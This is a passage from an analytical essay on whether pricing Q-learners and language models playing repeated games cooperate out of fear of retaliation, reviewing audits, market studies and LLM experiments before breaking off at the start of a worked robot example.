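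A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9 illustrates the gap. Suppose B cooperates except in the round after A has exploited it, when it defects once, and A has learned to cooperate in every state. If an experimenter forces A to defect once, A gets 5, then 0 while B retaliates, and 3 from then on. The discounted total is 29.3, so A does worse than the 30 it would get from steady cooperation. If A instead defected in every round, B would alternate between cooperating and defecting, and A would get 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, for a discounted total of about 31.1. B's retaliation therefore deters a single defection but not repeated defection, which is what a self-interested player would choose.

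### An audit of frozen sellers

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for such plans among sellers choosing from fifteen prices. They trained 1,024 pairs for two million rounds each in the same market as the 2020 experiment, then froze every table and ran all their tests on the frozen sellers. Their price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, and the pairs averaged 0.67.

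| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for one round | Rival's price fell in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs; the cut didn't pay in 946 |
| Force one seller up to the monopoly price for one round | Rival's price fell in 960 pairs |
| Calculate each seller's best plan against its partner | Profit could rise by 17.5% on average |
| Replace the partner with a grim trigger player | 1,577 of 2,048 sellers undercut it within four rounds |
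| Replace the partner with a seller from another run | Price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |

The first row confirms the earlier finding. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the other rows are evidence against punishment, but some are stronger evidence than others.

They give most weight to a finding about the return to high prices. In 914 pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 possible states. Prices were bound to recover after any disturbance, so the recovery doesn't show whether the sellers were enforcing an agreement. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported almost the same result for 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that sellers reliably restart cooperation. Two Pavlov players also return to mutual cooperation from every possible state, and with suitable payoffs their retaliation does deter defection, so a return from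 every state doesn't rule out punishment either.

Training made the pairs of tables return to their earlier prices more often and in fewer rounds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers, and these returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, after an average of 14 rounds. The trained pairs returned in 99% of trials, after about five rounds.

The second row repeats a result by Epivent and Lambin. A seller that raises its price gives its rival more customers, so the rival seems to have no reason to punish it. Calvano and colleagues had already replied in 2023 that a grim trigger player also responds to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase, though they found the behaviour puzzling. A price drop towards 1.58 after any disturbance would explain the behaviour without assuming punishment.

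The grim trigger and partner-swapping tests show that the sellers hadn't learned a general rule for dealing with rivals. But a seller whose learning is switched off can't discover that a new opponent will retaliate, so if it undercuts that opponent, we learn little about why it cooperated with its original partner. Two sellers that both punish deviations could also fail to coordinate if they had learned different ways to return to high prices. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues swapped partners with learning switched on. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

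Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn also found that frozen sellers did badly with new partners, but that high prices survived a change of partner when each seller could observe only its own last price. This second result is harder to reconcile with retaliation, because a frozen seller that sees only its own last price can't respond to its rival.

The strongest evidence in the audit is the 17.5% gain from the best plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treated each frozen partner as a fixed environment with 225 states and calculated the most profitable way to play against it, accounting for all its replies. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were playing their best response, and in only one pair were both doing so. As in the example above, the partner's reaction made a single price cut unprofitable, but not undercutting in general. Prices stayed high because the sellers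 had stopped experimenting before they found a better plan.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that both sellers were playing best responses in about half their sessions, and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check allowed only one change of price at a time, with the seller's later choices held fixed. The 2020 paper describes solving a system of linear equations, which fits this interpretation because the equations for a fully optimal plan are not linear. The two sets of training runs also differed. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan was smaller but still large, at 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to settle the matter, and the obvious next step is to run the same calculation on the original 1,000 sessions.

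It would also help to know whether a Q-learner can find these plans when it keeps exploring against a frozen partner, as in the second step of the frozen-weights test. If it can't, retaliation may be enough to deter Q-learning sellers, even though a seller that calculated perfectly could exploit it.

The audit also increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 while keeping training at two million rounds. The price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, and nearly every pair ended at the same price. These sellers had probably learned hardly anything about each other, so their prices are poor evidence for coordination of any kind. A table for 200 prices has eight million entries, most of which the sellers can't have visited even once. An index of 0.23 is a price of about 1.58, which is again the best price against a rival that chooses at random. The audit instead presents the result as support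 for its view that high prices depend on how far exploration covers the table.

All the sellers in the audit used Q-learning with a table, the same demand function and the same δ. Other designs gave different results. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, sellers took turns setting prices. They reached collusive equilibria when there were few prices to choose from, and more often cycled through high prices as the number of prices grew. Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025), in *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the table with a neural network and let costs rise over time. Their sellers kept profits high but did not develop robust punishment.

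### Conditions for a lasting high price

Simulations show how often high prices last under particular settings. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves when they must last. In its model, sellers experiment until a deadline and then always choose the price with the highest estimated value. A high price lasts for ever if two conditions hold at the deadline. First, every seller ranks the high price first, both in the current state and in the state where everyone charges it. Second, in the state where everyone charges the high price, no seller's estimate for any other price exceeds the value of charging the high price for ever.

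In the market above, if both sellers charge 1.925 forever, each earns profits worth 0.337/0.05, or about 6.75. The next table shows three values a seller might estimate for cutting its price to 1.66, depending on what it has learned.

| What the seller has learned about cutting | Estimate | Does the high price last? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the estimate is still at a starting value of 0 | 0 | Yes |
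| The rival switches to the competitive price for good | 4.65 | Yes |
| The rival never responds | 8.23 | No |

The second figure is 0.412 for the cut plus 0.95 times the value of earning competitive profits forever. The third is the value of earning 0.412 in every round. A seller with either of the first two estimates will keep charging 1.925, and its sales records will be identical in both cases. Calvano and colleagues call the first case spurious collusion and the second genuine collusion.

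Chica and colleagues show that the learned tables can implement several strategies. Under "naive collusion", sellers charge the high price whatever happened before. This is an equilibrium only if the high price is already an equilibrium of a single round. The tables can also implement a grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if δ is above the usual threshold, or a gradual return to the high price after a deviation, similar to the recoveries in the simulations.

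They also prove that sellers starting with every estimate at zero can lock in a high price without ever trying to undercut each other. The proof covers only the case in which every seller happens to choose the high price in every round of experimentation, so the guaranteed probability is tiny, at most 1 in 50,625 for two sellers and 15 prices. The result shows that learning alone can produce high prices without punishment, but not that it often does. The same argument shows that sellers can also lock in the competitive price by chance.

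### Software in real markets

Real sellers may never reach the collusive outcomes found in simulations. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. The sellers must also start at the same time with the same algorithm and settings, even though another pricing rule would earn more. Den Boer and his co-authors therefore suggest that the firms would first need an explicit cartel agreement. Calvano and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection about time, noting that prices start to rise long before learning is complete and that firms can train their software before using it.

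Economists have nevertheless found higher prices where firms use pricing software. Chica and colleagues report that in a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, adopting the software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the effect seems to involve competition between stations. Tinoco and colleagues add that in local markets with two stations, margins were higher when both used the software.

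This pattern fits retaliation, since a station can't rely on a rival that doesn't respond to prices. It fits lock-in without retaliation equally well, because Chica and colleagues point out that their conditions must hold for every seller, so one rival that prices differently is enough to break a high price. A shared supplier could also explain the pattern. Chica and colleagues cite a model by Harrington in which a software vendor that serves competing firms chooses a design that raises the industry's profit. In a case against the software company RealPage, the US Department of Justice alleged that landlords had coordinated rents through a program that pooled their private data.

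Musolff studied sellers on Amazon's marketplace. Tinoco and colleagues describe the findings as similar to those from the petrol stations, in that repricing software narrowed the differences between sellers' prices and aligned their behaviour. Sellers that respond to each other's prices are acting contingently, but they are not necessarily punishing each other. In most markets a firm's best price falls when its rival's price falls, so a program that only maximises current profit will also follow a cut.

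Brown and MacKay show how this kind of response can raise prices without collusion when one firm can change its prices faster than another. To illustrate with the market from the simulations, suppose that a slow seller sets its price once a day, and a fast seller sees that price and immediately chooses its best reply. If the slow seller charges the competitive price of 1.473, the fast one does the same and each earns 0.223. If the slow seller charges 1.64 instead, the fast one's best reply is about 1.55, and the slow seller earns 0.237 while the fast one earns 0.295.

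Both prices are above the competitive level, and neither seller is giving up current profit to deter the other from cutting its price. The slow seller avoids low prices because the fast one would match much of any cut within the same day. If an observer forced the slow seller to cut its price, the fast seller would cut its own, and the observer might call this retaliation. Forcing the slow seller's price up is more informative, because a fast seller choosing its best reply will raise its own price, whereas the Q-learners usually cut theirs.

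If prices rise because one petrol station can reprice faster than its rival, they should rise as soon as one of the two adopts the software. Mutual retaliation between programs requires both stations to have it, so markets with a single adopter help separate these two explanations. They don't help separate retaliation from lock-in, because under both a single adopter should make little difference.

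Market data usually don't include sellers' costs, and without them researchers can't even tell whether prices are high. If two sellers in the simulated market charge 1.78, their price is about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price when each unit costs them 1, but it is the competitive price when each unit costs them 1.35. Researchers can sometimes observe costs, as with wholesale fuel, but many online sellers keep theirs private.

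Even with known costs, T would be as hard to estimate as it was in the trenches. Where programs respond to every price cut within minutes, the data contain almost no unanswered cuts. The slow price changes that follow a shift in costs or demand don't help, because they affect all sellers at once. In a note to their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the studies of petrol stations and of Amazon typically can't identify the mechanism behind the higher prices.

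Access to the software would help more than further price records. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in a simulated copy of the market. An investigator could then force price cuts and rises, hold a rival's price fixed, and let one program keep learning against a frozen copy of the other. Because prices collapsed after partner swaps, the investigator would need the programs of all the competing firms, in the versions that had learned together.

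## Language models playing repeated games

In each round of a repeated game, the experimenter sends the language model a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far, and the model replies with its next move. Its weights usually stay fixed throughout the game, so these experiments already include the frozen-weights test, and any response to the partner must come from the prompt. The experimenter can also force a deviation by writing a defection into the history. This makes contingency easier to test in language models than in the other agents.

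The payoffs are harder to establish for language models. A jay ate its pellets, and a Q-learner updated its estimates after every profit, but when a language model "earns" 5 points, the number is only text in a prompt. The model's training may never have rewarded it for scoring points in a game. The stated payoffs can therefore form a prisoner's dilemma even if the payoffs that affect the model's choices form a different game, or if payoffs don't affect its choices at all.

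The model was also trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, including the advice to copy the partner's last move and to defect in the final round. Its moves may follow patterns in that text, or depend on how the experimenter worded the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early attempt to address the effect of wording, in which Lorè and Heydari (2023) separated a model's response to a game's structure from its response to framing, such as a prompt that presents the partner as a casual friend.

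### Multiplying the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the order of T, R, P and S or any threshold for δ, so an agent that cares only about its points should behave exactly as before. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on five commercial models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds, knowing the length in advance, and each copy's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish. The payoffs were penalties in a story about a criminal interrogation, with T = 0, R = 2, P = 6 and S = 10, so lower numbers were better. The researchers multiplied them by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and ran a total of 10,000 games in five languages.

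The last two columns of the table give the cooperation rate of "cooperative" agents minus that of "selfish" ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Persona effect, factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect, larger factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
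| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation changed with the scale of the penalties by more than chance would easily explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size, although the game was the same.

Han and colleagues point out that the prediction of no change assumes the agent cares only about the penalties. Suppose a model also values the act of cooperating as much as avoiding 1 penalty point. When the penalties are multiplied by 0.1, defecting saves it 0.2 points against a cooperator and 0.4 against a defector, so it does better to cooperate either way and is effectively in a harmony game. When they are multiplied by 1, defecting saves 2 or 4 points, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A fixed preference for cooperating therefore predicts less cooperation as the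 stakes rise. Qwen's cooperation did fall slightly, but Grok's and GPT's rose, so this can't be the general explanation. Concern for the partner can't explain the rise either, because the partner's penalties grow by the same factor as the agent's own.

The effect of the personas suggests a simpler problem, which is that the models may have mistaken penalties for rewards. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Han and colleagues don't explain this, but we would expect it if the models had made that mistake. The two actions were called Option A and Option B, and B was the cooperative one. If the numbers are rewards, two players who choose A get 6 each, two who choose B get 2 each, and B gives a higher reward than A whatever the partner does. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but B is now the selfish choice. A "selfish" model that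 misread the numbers would choose B, and the researchers would record this as cooperation.

The Arabic and Chinese prompts make this mistake easy, because they list penalties but tell the agent to maximise a reward. They can't explain all of Qwen's reversal, though. The average effect over the five languages was −91 points, so even if it were −100 in both Arabic and Chinese, it would have to average about −85 in the other three. Asking each model what it would lose under each pair of moves would show whether it had understood the game.

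An earlier version of the experiment shows that the mistake is easy to make. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) gave the same matrix, at three scales, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and also found that cooperation depended on the size of the payoffs. They list the payoffs as T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, which would make Option A the cooperative choice, but they count A as defection, which is right only if the numbers are penalties.

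Failing the scaling test can show that something besides the strategic structure affects a model's choices. Passing it is uninformative, because a model that ignores the payoffs completely will also pass. The test can't separate reciprocity from general cooperativeness, since scaling the payoffs shouldn't change the choices under either explanation. It also can't separate the effect of the numbers' size from the effect of how they are written, because the smallest payoffs are also decimals, and unfamiliar decimals may make a famous game harder to recognise.

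### Labels, names and order

The words "cooperate" and "defect" can produce cooperation by themselves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models from 2024 play 50 rounds against copies of themselves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They report how far play was from equilibrium, which here is roughly twice the cooperation rate, so the approximate rates below are half their figures.

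| Model | Asked only for a move | Asked to reason step by step first | Asked to reason privately first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 15% | 67% |

The three larger models cooperated in every round when they had to answer immediately. They still did so when the researchers removed the name of the game or rescaled the payoffs, but not when the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. Because the cooperation depended on the labels even though it survived a change of payoffs, it is hard to attribute to either the payoffs or the threat of retaliation.

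The models were not good at strategic play even when the games were neutrally worded. In 48 such games with random payoffs, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% and Llama-3-70B in none.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined which move each model would make if processing stopped after a given layer. In Llama-3-8B, defection was the more likely move for about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 0.95, but the final layer reduced it to 0.39. In Llama-3-70B, the probability after the final layer was 0.82. The researchers could also shift the smaller model from defection to near-certain cooperation by adjusting one component of its internal activity. This is direct evidence of a general push towards cooperation, at least when the prompt contains those words.

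The larger models still responded to their partners. When one of them played against Llama-3-8B, which almost always defects, its cooperation collapsed. The label apparently started the cooperation, and the partner's behaviour determined whether it lasted. A researcher who tested only whether cooperation depended on the partner's behaviour would have found that it did, and might have concluded that reciprocity explained the perfect record of cooperation between two large models.

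*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested how changes to the prompt affected 12 open-weight models in five kinds of game, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, but this was unusual. Across all the games, presenting the same information differently affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by adding a new persona or giving the actions morally loaded names, affected it in 56 of 111. Most of these models therefore tolerate reformatting fairly well, but an experimenter has to check each one.

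Bin Tareaf's design also addresses the possibility that a model cooperates because it recognises the game. One version keeps the payoffs but changes the story and the action names, and another adds the game's name to the prompt. Bin Tareaf also asks the model separately whether it recognises the experiment. If a model cooperates equally often with a new story and with the name added, it is unlikely to be cooperating because it recognises the name. It may still recognise the payoffs, since 5, 3, 1 and 0 appear throughout the literature.

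### Changing the game and keeping the words

Changing the order of the payoffs is a more direct way to test whether they matter. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports a weaker form of this test, with harsh, conventional and mild versions of the prisoner's dilemma. On average, all the models cooperated more in the mild version and less in the harsh one. The models evidently used the payoffs to some extent, but every version was still a prisoner's dilemma, so either retaliation or partial concern for the partner could produce this trend.

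*NetworkGames* (2025) replaced the prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt (R = 5, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0), played by agents whose prompts gave them different personality types. Cooperation averaged 53%, only slightly more than in the dilemma. In this stag hunt, cooperating earns more on average than defecting if the partner is more than one-third likely to cooperate. At 53%, cooperating earns an average of 2.6 points and defecting earns 2.1. Cooperation varied widely between pairs, and some agents may have been right to expect defection. But if the payoffs had been the main cause of the agents' behaviour, removing the temptation to defect should have changed it much more. Agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated more than "thinking" ones in both games, which suggests that the personality descriptions mattered more than the payoffs.

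Newer models seem to do better. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), some prompts included a score for how similar the partner was to the model. The models often hunted the stag without any score, and a low score made them more cautious. Claude, for example, hunted the stag less often when the score was below 80% than when it had no score, but still did so at least half the time at a score of zero. This is a sensible response to strategic risk. The GPT model's rate did not rise or fall steadily with the score, which the paper can't explain in game-theoretic terms.

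Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran a stag hunt too. All four models settled on an equilibrium when asked only for a move, but the distance measure gives mutual cooperation and mutual defection the same score, so a score near zero doesn't show which one they chose.

Bin Tareaf's most drastic variant turns the dilemma into a harmony game, where cooperation earns more points whatever the partner does. A model that defects there has misread the payoffs or is ignoring them. Cooperation in both games is harder to interpret, because the model may be following the payoffs in the harmony game or cooperating regardless of them. For very cooperative models, Deadlock would be a better replacement, because a model that kept cooperating there could hardly be trying to maximise its points.

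In a bargaining game from the same study, most models failed to adjust correctly to altered payoffs. One player offers a share of 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in the altered version the responder gets 40, so it should reject any offer below 40 and accept any above. Of the twelve models, only the one trained specifically to reason set its threshold correctly. Two moved theirs part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. If a model can't adjust to a change this simple, its cooperation in a dilemma is weak evidence about the dilemma's payoffs.

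### Shortening the future

Retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the players are likely to meet again, so a reciprocator that thinks ahead should cooperate less as the chance of stopping rises. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which language models played each other and ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt gave the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) and the chance that the match would end after each round. These are the cooperation rates of the more advanced models in the tournaments:

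| Chance of stopping | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, grim trigger needs a δ of at least 0.5 and tit-for-tat needs 0.67. Retaliation can therefore support cooperation in the first two rows but not in the third. Gemini's cooperation rates follow this pattern closely. Matches in the third row lasted only 1.3 rounds on average, so most of Gemini's moves there were opening moves, and its near-total defection can't be a response to partners who defected.

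GPT-4o mini did the opposite and cooperated most when future rounds hardly mattered. It still retaliated in five of the roughly six cases in the 75% tournament where it could respond to a defection. Because it reciprocated without adjusting to the length of the game, the prospect of retaliation poorly explains its own cooperation.

This design separates forward-looking reciprocity from general cooperativeness better than payoff scaling does. Its weaknesses are that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, that the models' training data surely included the idea that cooperation depends on the "shadow of the future", and that the actions kept their usual labels, C and D.

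*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested newer models and used neutral letters in random order. It covers 25 models and 38 games, most of them ten rounds long with the length stated in the prompt. The nine frontier models played only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat and always defect, so the experimenter determined much of the variation in their partners' behaviour. The table gives cooperation rates for three models that behaved very differently.

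| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | Below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round 9 and in none in round 10. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns the most against tit-for-tat with the usual payoffs. GPT-5 Nano always defected, which is consistent with backward induction from the last round, but a model that never considered the future would also always defect.

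Affonso interprets Claude's 57% cooperation in the final round as a sign that cooperation is a "terminal value", something the model pursues for its own sake. But Claude's usual response rates, given by the other two figures, would also produce 57% cooperation in round 10 if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round 9. This is plausible, since its opponents included several frequent defectors. Claude may therefore have treated the final round like any other, reciprocating its partner's previous move.

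A player that does this when no rounds remain is behaving as it would in a stag hunt. The stated payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, but the effective payoffs may have R above T and P above S. Affonso acknowledges that the model may instead not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. Telling the model explicitly "this is the last round" would test whether it had overlooked the ending.

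The estimates for frontier models are imprecise because each model played only one trial per combination of game and opponent. The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent, since it reports 54,560 for one of its two designs but 51,906 for both together. The paper did not test its planned variations in story, goal and personality at scale, so its use of neutral letters controls for loaded labels but not for other kinds of wording.

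Cooperation also varied widely between language models in Affonso's results, so treating them as one kind of agent would be misleading. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but was 48% in GPT-5.4. In Google's models, it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. The models faced the same stated payoffs, so the differences must come largely from the models.

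### Fixed and shuffled partners

Changing partners every round removes the prospect of retaliation without ending the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared fixed and shuffled partners over 100 rounds, using five small open models and payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Its human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. People in that experiment cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% with shuffled ones, so their cooperation depended heavily on meeting the same person again.

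The models did not show this drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, Gemma 7B went from 93% to 88%, and Phi Mini rose from 28% to 50%. This looks like general cooperativeness in Qwen and Gemma, but the design has several problems. In the shuffled condition, the partner was also an agent without memory, so two things changed at once. Each model played each condition only once, and 100 consecutive rounds with the same history provide much less evidence than 100 independent observations. The prompt also told the models that they were humans who could compute the best strategy only to a limited extent, which may have made them less likely to take the change of partners into account.

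Gao and Raffo called the actions Blue and Yellow to avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect". But Blue was always the cooperative action and always came first in the fixed-partner prompt, so a model that preferred the first option would have produced Qwen's perfect record. Swapping the colours and their order would distinguish that preference from cooperation, and Bin Tareaf's 58-point effect is a reason to do so. A better test would also keep the partner's memory the same and vary only whether the partner returns.

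### Recognising strategies from moves

Researchers use three main methods to infer a model's strategy from its moves. They calculate response rates (as Affonso did), look for a standard strategy that matches every move, or train a program to recognise strategies from examples. The last two methods label each game with a strategy, whereas the maximum-likelihood method used with people estimates how common each strategy is in a population.

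Han and colleagues first checked each ten-round record against four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and Pavlov. If exactly one fitted, they assigned it to the record. If several or none fitted, they used a neural network to pick the most similar one. They had trained the network on artificial games played by the four strategies, and it labelled 94% of such games correctly even when the players made occasional mistakes. Huynh and colleagues had used a similar method in 2025.

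A network that is accurate on artificial games may not be accurate on language models, because a model may be following none of the four strategies. Suppose the model's partner cooperates in all ten rounds and the model defects only in round 5. Always cooperate and tit-for-tat each mispredict one move, Pavlov mispredicts two and always defect mispredicts nine. The two best candidates can't be distinguished because the partner never defected, but the network will still output one of them.

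In Han and colleagues' data, 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the Pavlov labels went to games that matched none of the four strategies exactly, so they treat a label as showing only that play resembled a strategy. They also found that a model's own last move generally predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did. Stevens and Stephens found much the same in jays.

Both grim trigger and tit-for-tat defect after a partner defects, so a low rate of cooperation after defection can't distinguish them. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger because they almost never cooperated after a defection. But the two strategies differ when a partner that once defected starts to cooperate again, since tit-for-tat then cooperates and grim trigger keeps defecting. A rate that combines all cases of partner cooperation hides this difference.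 An experimenter could test for it by giving the models a history in which the partner defects once early on and then cooperates for several rounds.

A model may also encode its partner's behaviour without responding to it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave Llama-3-8B 100 prompts with invented game histories. The partner had repeatedly defected in half of them and repeatedly cooperated in the other half. A simple classifier could identify the kind of history from the model's internal activity at any layer, but the model's preferred move was defection in all 100 cases.

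### Stated reasons as evidence

Unlike a jay or a Q-learner, a language model can explain its move. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 explanations and had two other language models classify a tenth of them. About three quarters of the explanations on which the classifiers agreed discussed the opponent's likely behaviour. Gemini mentioned the length of the game more often than GPT-4o mini and adjusted to it better. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning was instrumental to the decisions.

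Their comparisons within each tournament support this less clearly. With a 10% chance of stopping, Gemini cooperated 87% of the time when it mentioned the horizon and 85% when it didn't. With a 25% chance, the figures were 63% and 82%. In the 75% tournament, only two of its 148 classified explanations left out the horizon, so there was almost nothing to compare. The explanations also came from different situations, and a model whose opponent has just defected may be more likely both to mention the horizon and to defect, even if mentioning it has no effect.

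Some of the models' explanations don't justify their moves. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini correctly cited the chance of the game ending, then cooperated because doing so "could foster trust". With δ at 0.25, the expected gain from a partner's future cooperation was too small to make up for the points it gave up by cooperating.

In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models that cooperated consistently often wrote about retaliation. One example is Llama 4 Scout in the traveller's dilemma, where two players name amounts and the one who names less gains at the other's expense. In round 121, with up to 80 earlier rounds in view, it wrote that the opponent might retaliate and mentioned tit-for-tat, but also noted that both players had "cooperated perfectly so far". It had no recent defection to show how this opponent would respond, so its expectation of retaliation must have come largely from general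 knowledge about such games. That may be a good reason to cooperate, but it isn't evidence that the opponent was a reciprocator.

Written reasoning can affect what a model does. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, asking Llama-3-70B to reason step by step took it from complete cooperation to almost none. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the instruction and kept the game the same. But it doesn't show that the reasons a model gives determine its move. To test that, a researcher could delete any sentence about retaliation from the model's reasoning, let the model continue from the edited text, and see whether it still cooperates.

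### Strategic reasoning or learned habits

The strongest evidence for strategic reasoning comes from Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating when the future became too short for retaliation to matter, and Gemini 3 Pro stopped when no future rounds remained. A general tendency to cooperate can't explain either result. Two separate studies found this same sensitivity to the horizon with different prompts, and Affonso used neutral, shuffled labels, which makes a response to loaded words unlikely.

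Familiarity with the games can still explain the results, because both studies used well-known games for which "defect in the last round" and "cooperate if the game is long" are standard lessons. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that a model can't look up the best move against an unfamiliar opponent when the ending is uncertain. This is a fair point about the details of play, but a model needs only the general lesson to defect when the chance of stopping is 75%. In a harmony game with an announced last round, a model that understood the payoffs would keep cooperating, while one that had learned only to defect at the end would defect.

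The case against strategic reasoning is strongest for the models that cooperate because of a label or change their behaviour with the size of the numbers, and it may not extend to others. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied models from 2024, Han and colleagues tested mostly small or fast commercial models, and neither group tested Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro. A model that is sensitive to wording may also still have some strategic ability, since people's choices depend on wording too. A model that misreads penalties as rewards may be reasoning correctly from the wrong payoffs.

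The evidence suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 reciprocates, in the sense that its choices depend on what its partner does, but gives little support to the idea that it cooperates for fear of retaliation. Testing it in single rounds against new partners, with neutral labels and unfamiliar payoffs, would help to show why it cooperates. If it still cooperated when told that its partner was likely to cooperate, and defected when told that its partner was likely to defect, its effective payoffs would look like those of a stag hunt.

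## A sequence of tests, worked through on one example

In this invented example, a hospital has two delivery robots, A and B, which learned by reinforcement learning in a simulation of the building. When they meet in a narrow corridor, each can give way, by slowing down and keeping to the wall, or push on at full speed down the middle. Each robot gives way in 95% of meetings. A researcher who wants to know whether retaliation or the payoffs explain this can combine the tests from the earlier sections into four steps.

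### Step 1: Fix the player, the round and the reward

Which game the robots are playing depends on whose reward the training tried to increase. Suppose that when one robot pushes on and the other gives way, the first earns 3.8 points and the second 0.4. If both give way, each gets 3.0, and if both push on, each gets 0.9. If the training tried to increase each robot's own reward, the robots are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it tried to increase their total reward, the payoffs are 6.0 when both give way, 4.2 when one does and 1.8 when neither does. Giving way then raises the total whatever the other robot does, so the robots are in a harmony game. A researcher who looked only at individual rewards would mistake this for a prisoner's dilemma and look for retaliation, which the robots don't need in order to cooperate.

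A and B may also be copies of one learner. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners trained this way can learn to cooperate. The researcher can still treat the finished robots as two players, because the researcher can make one push on without interfering with the other.

The two robots' payoffs may differ, so the researcher should make a payoff table for each. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) likewise states the conditions for a social dilemma separately for each agent. If A carries urgent medicines and B carries laundry, a delay may reduce A's payoff far more than B's, and the two could be playing different games. To keep the example short, we'll assume that their payoffs are the same.

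A round starts when the robots come within ten metres of each other and ends when both have left the corridor. Some behaviour, such as slowing to half speed, will fall between the two actions. Leibo and colleagues had the same problem and classified policies by setting a threshold on a continuous measure. It is best to choose the threshold before seeing any payoffs, then check whether a different one changes the result.

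The researcher should take the reward from the training code. In this example, a robot gets up to 5 points for clearing the corridor and loses some for each second of delay, and its reward can fall to −15 after a collision. If the robot also earns a bonus for delivering on time, the researcher has to count a lost bonus in the payoff of the meeting that caused the delay, even though the robot loses it minutes later.

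The training code also gives the continuation weight, δ. If the robots discount reward by 1% per decision and make about 22 decisions between meetings, δ is about 0.99²², or 0.8.

A mistake in this step affects every later calculation. For example, choosing the wrong reward can produce a precise estimate of T for a quantity that the robots never learned to increase.

### Step 2: Force all four pairs of actions

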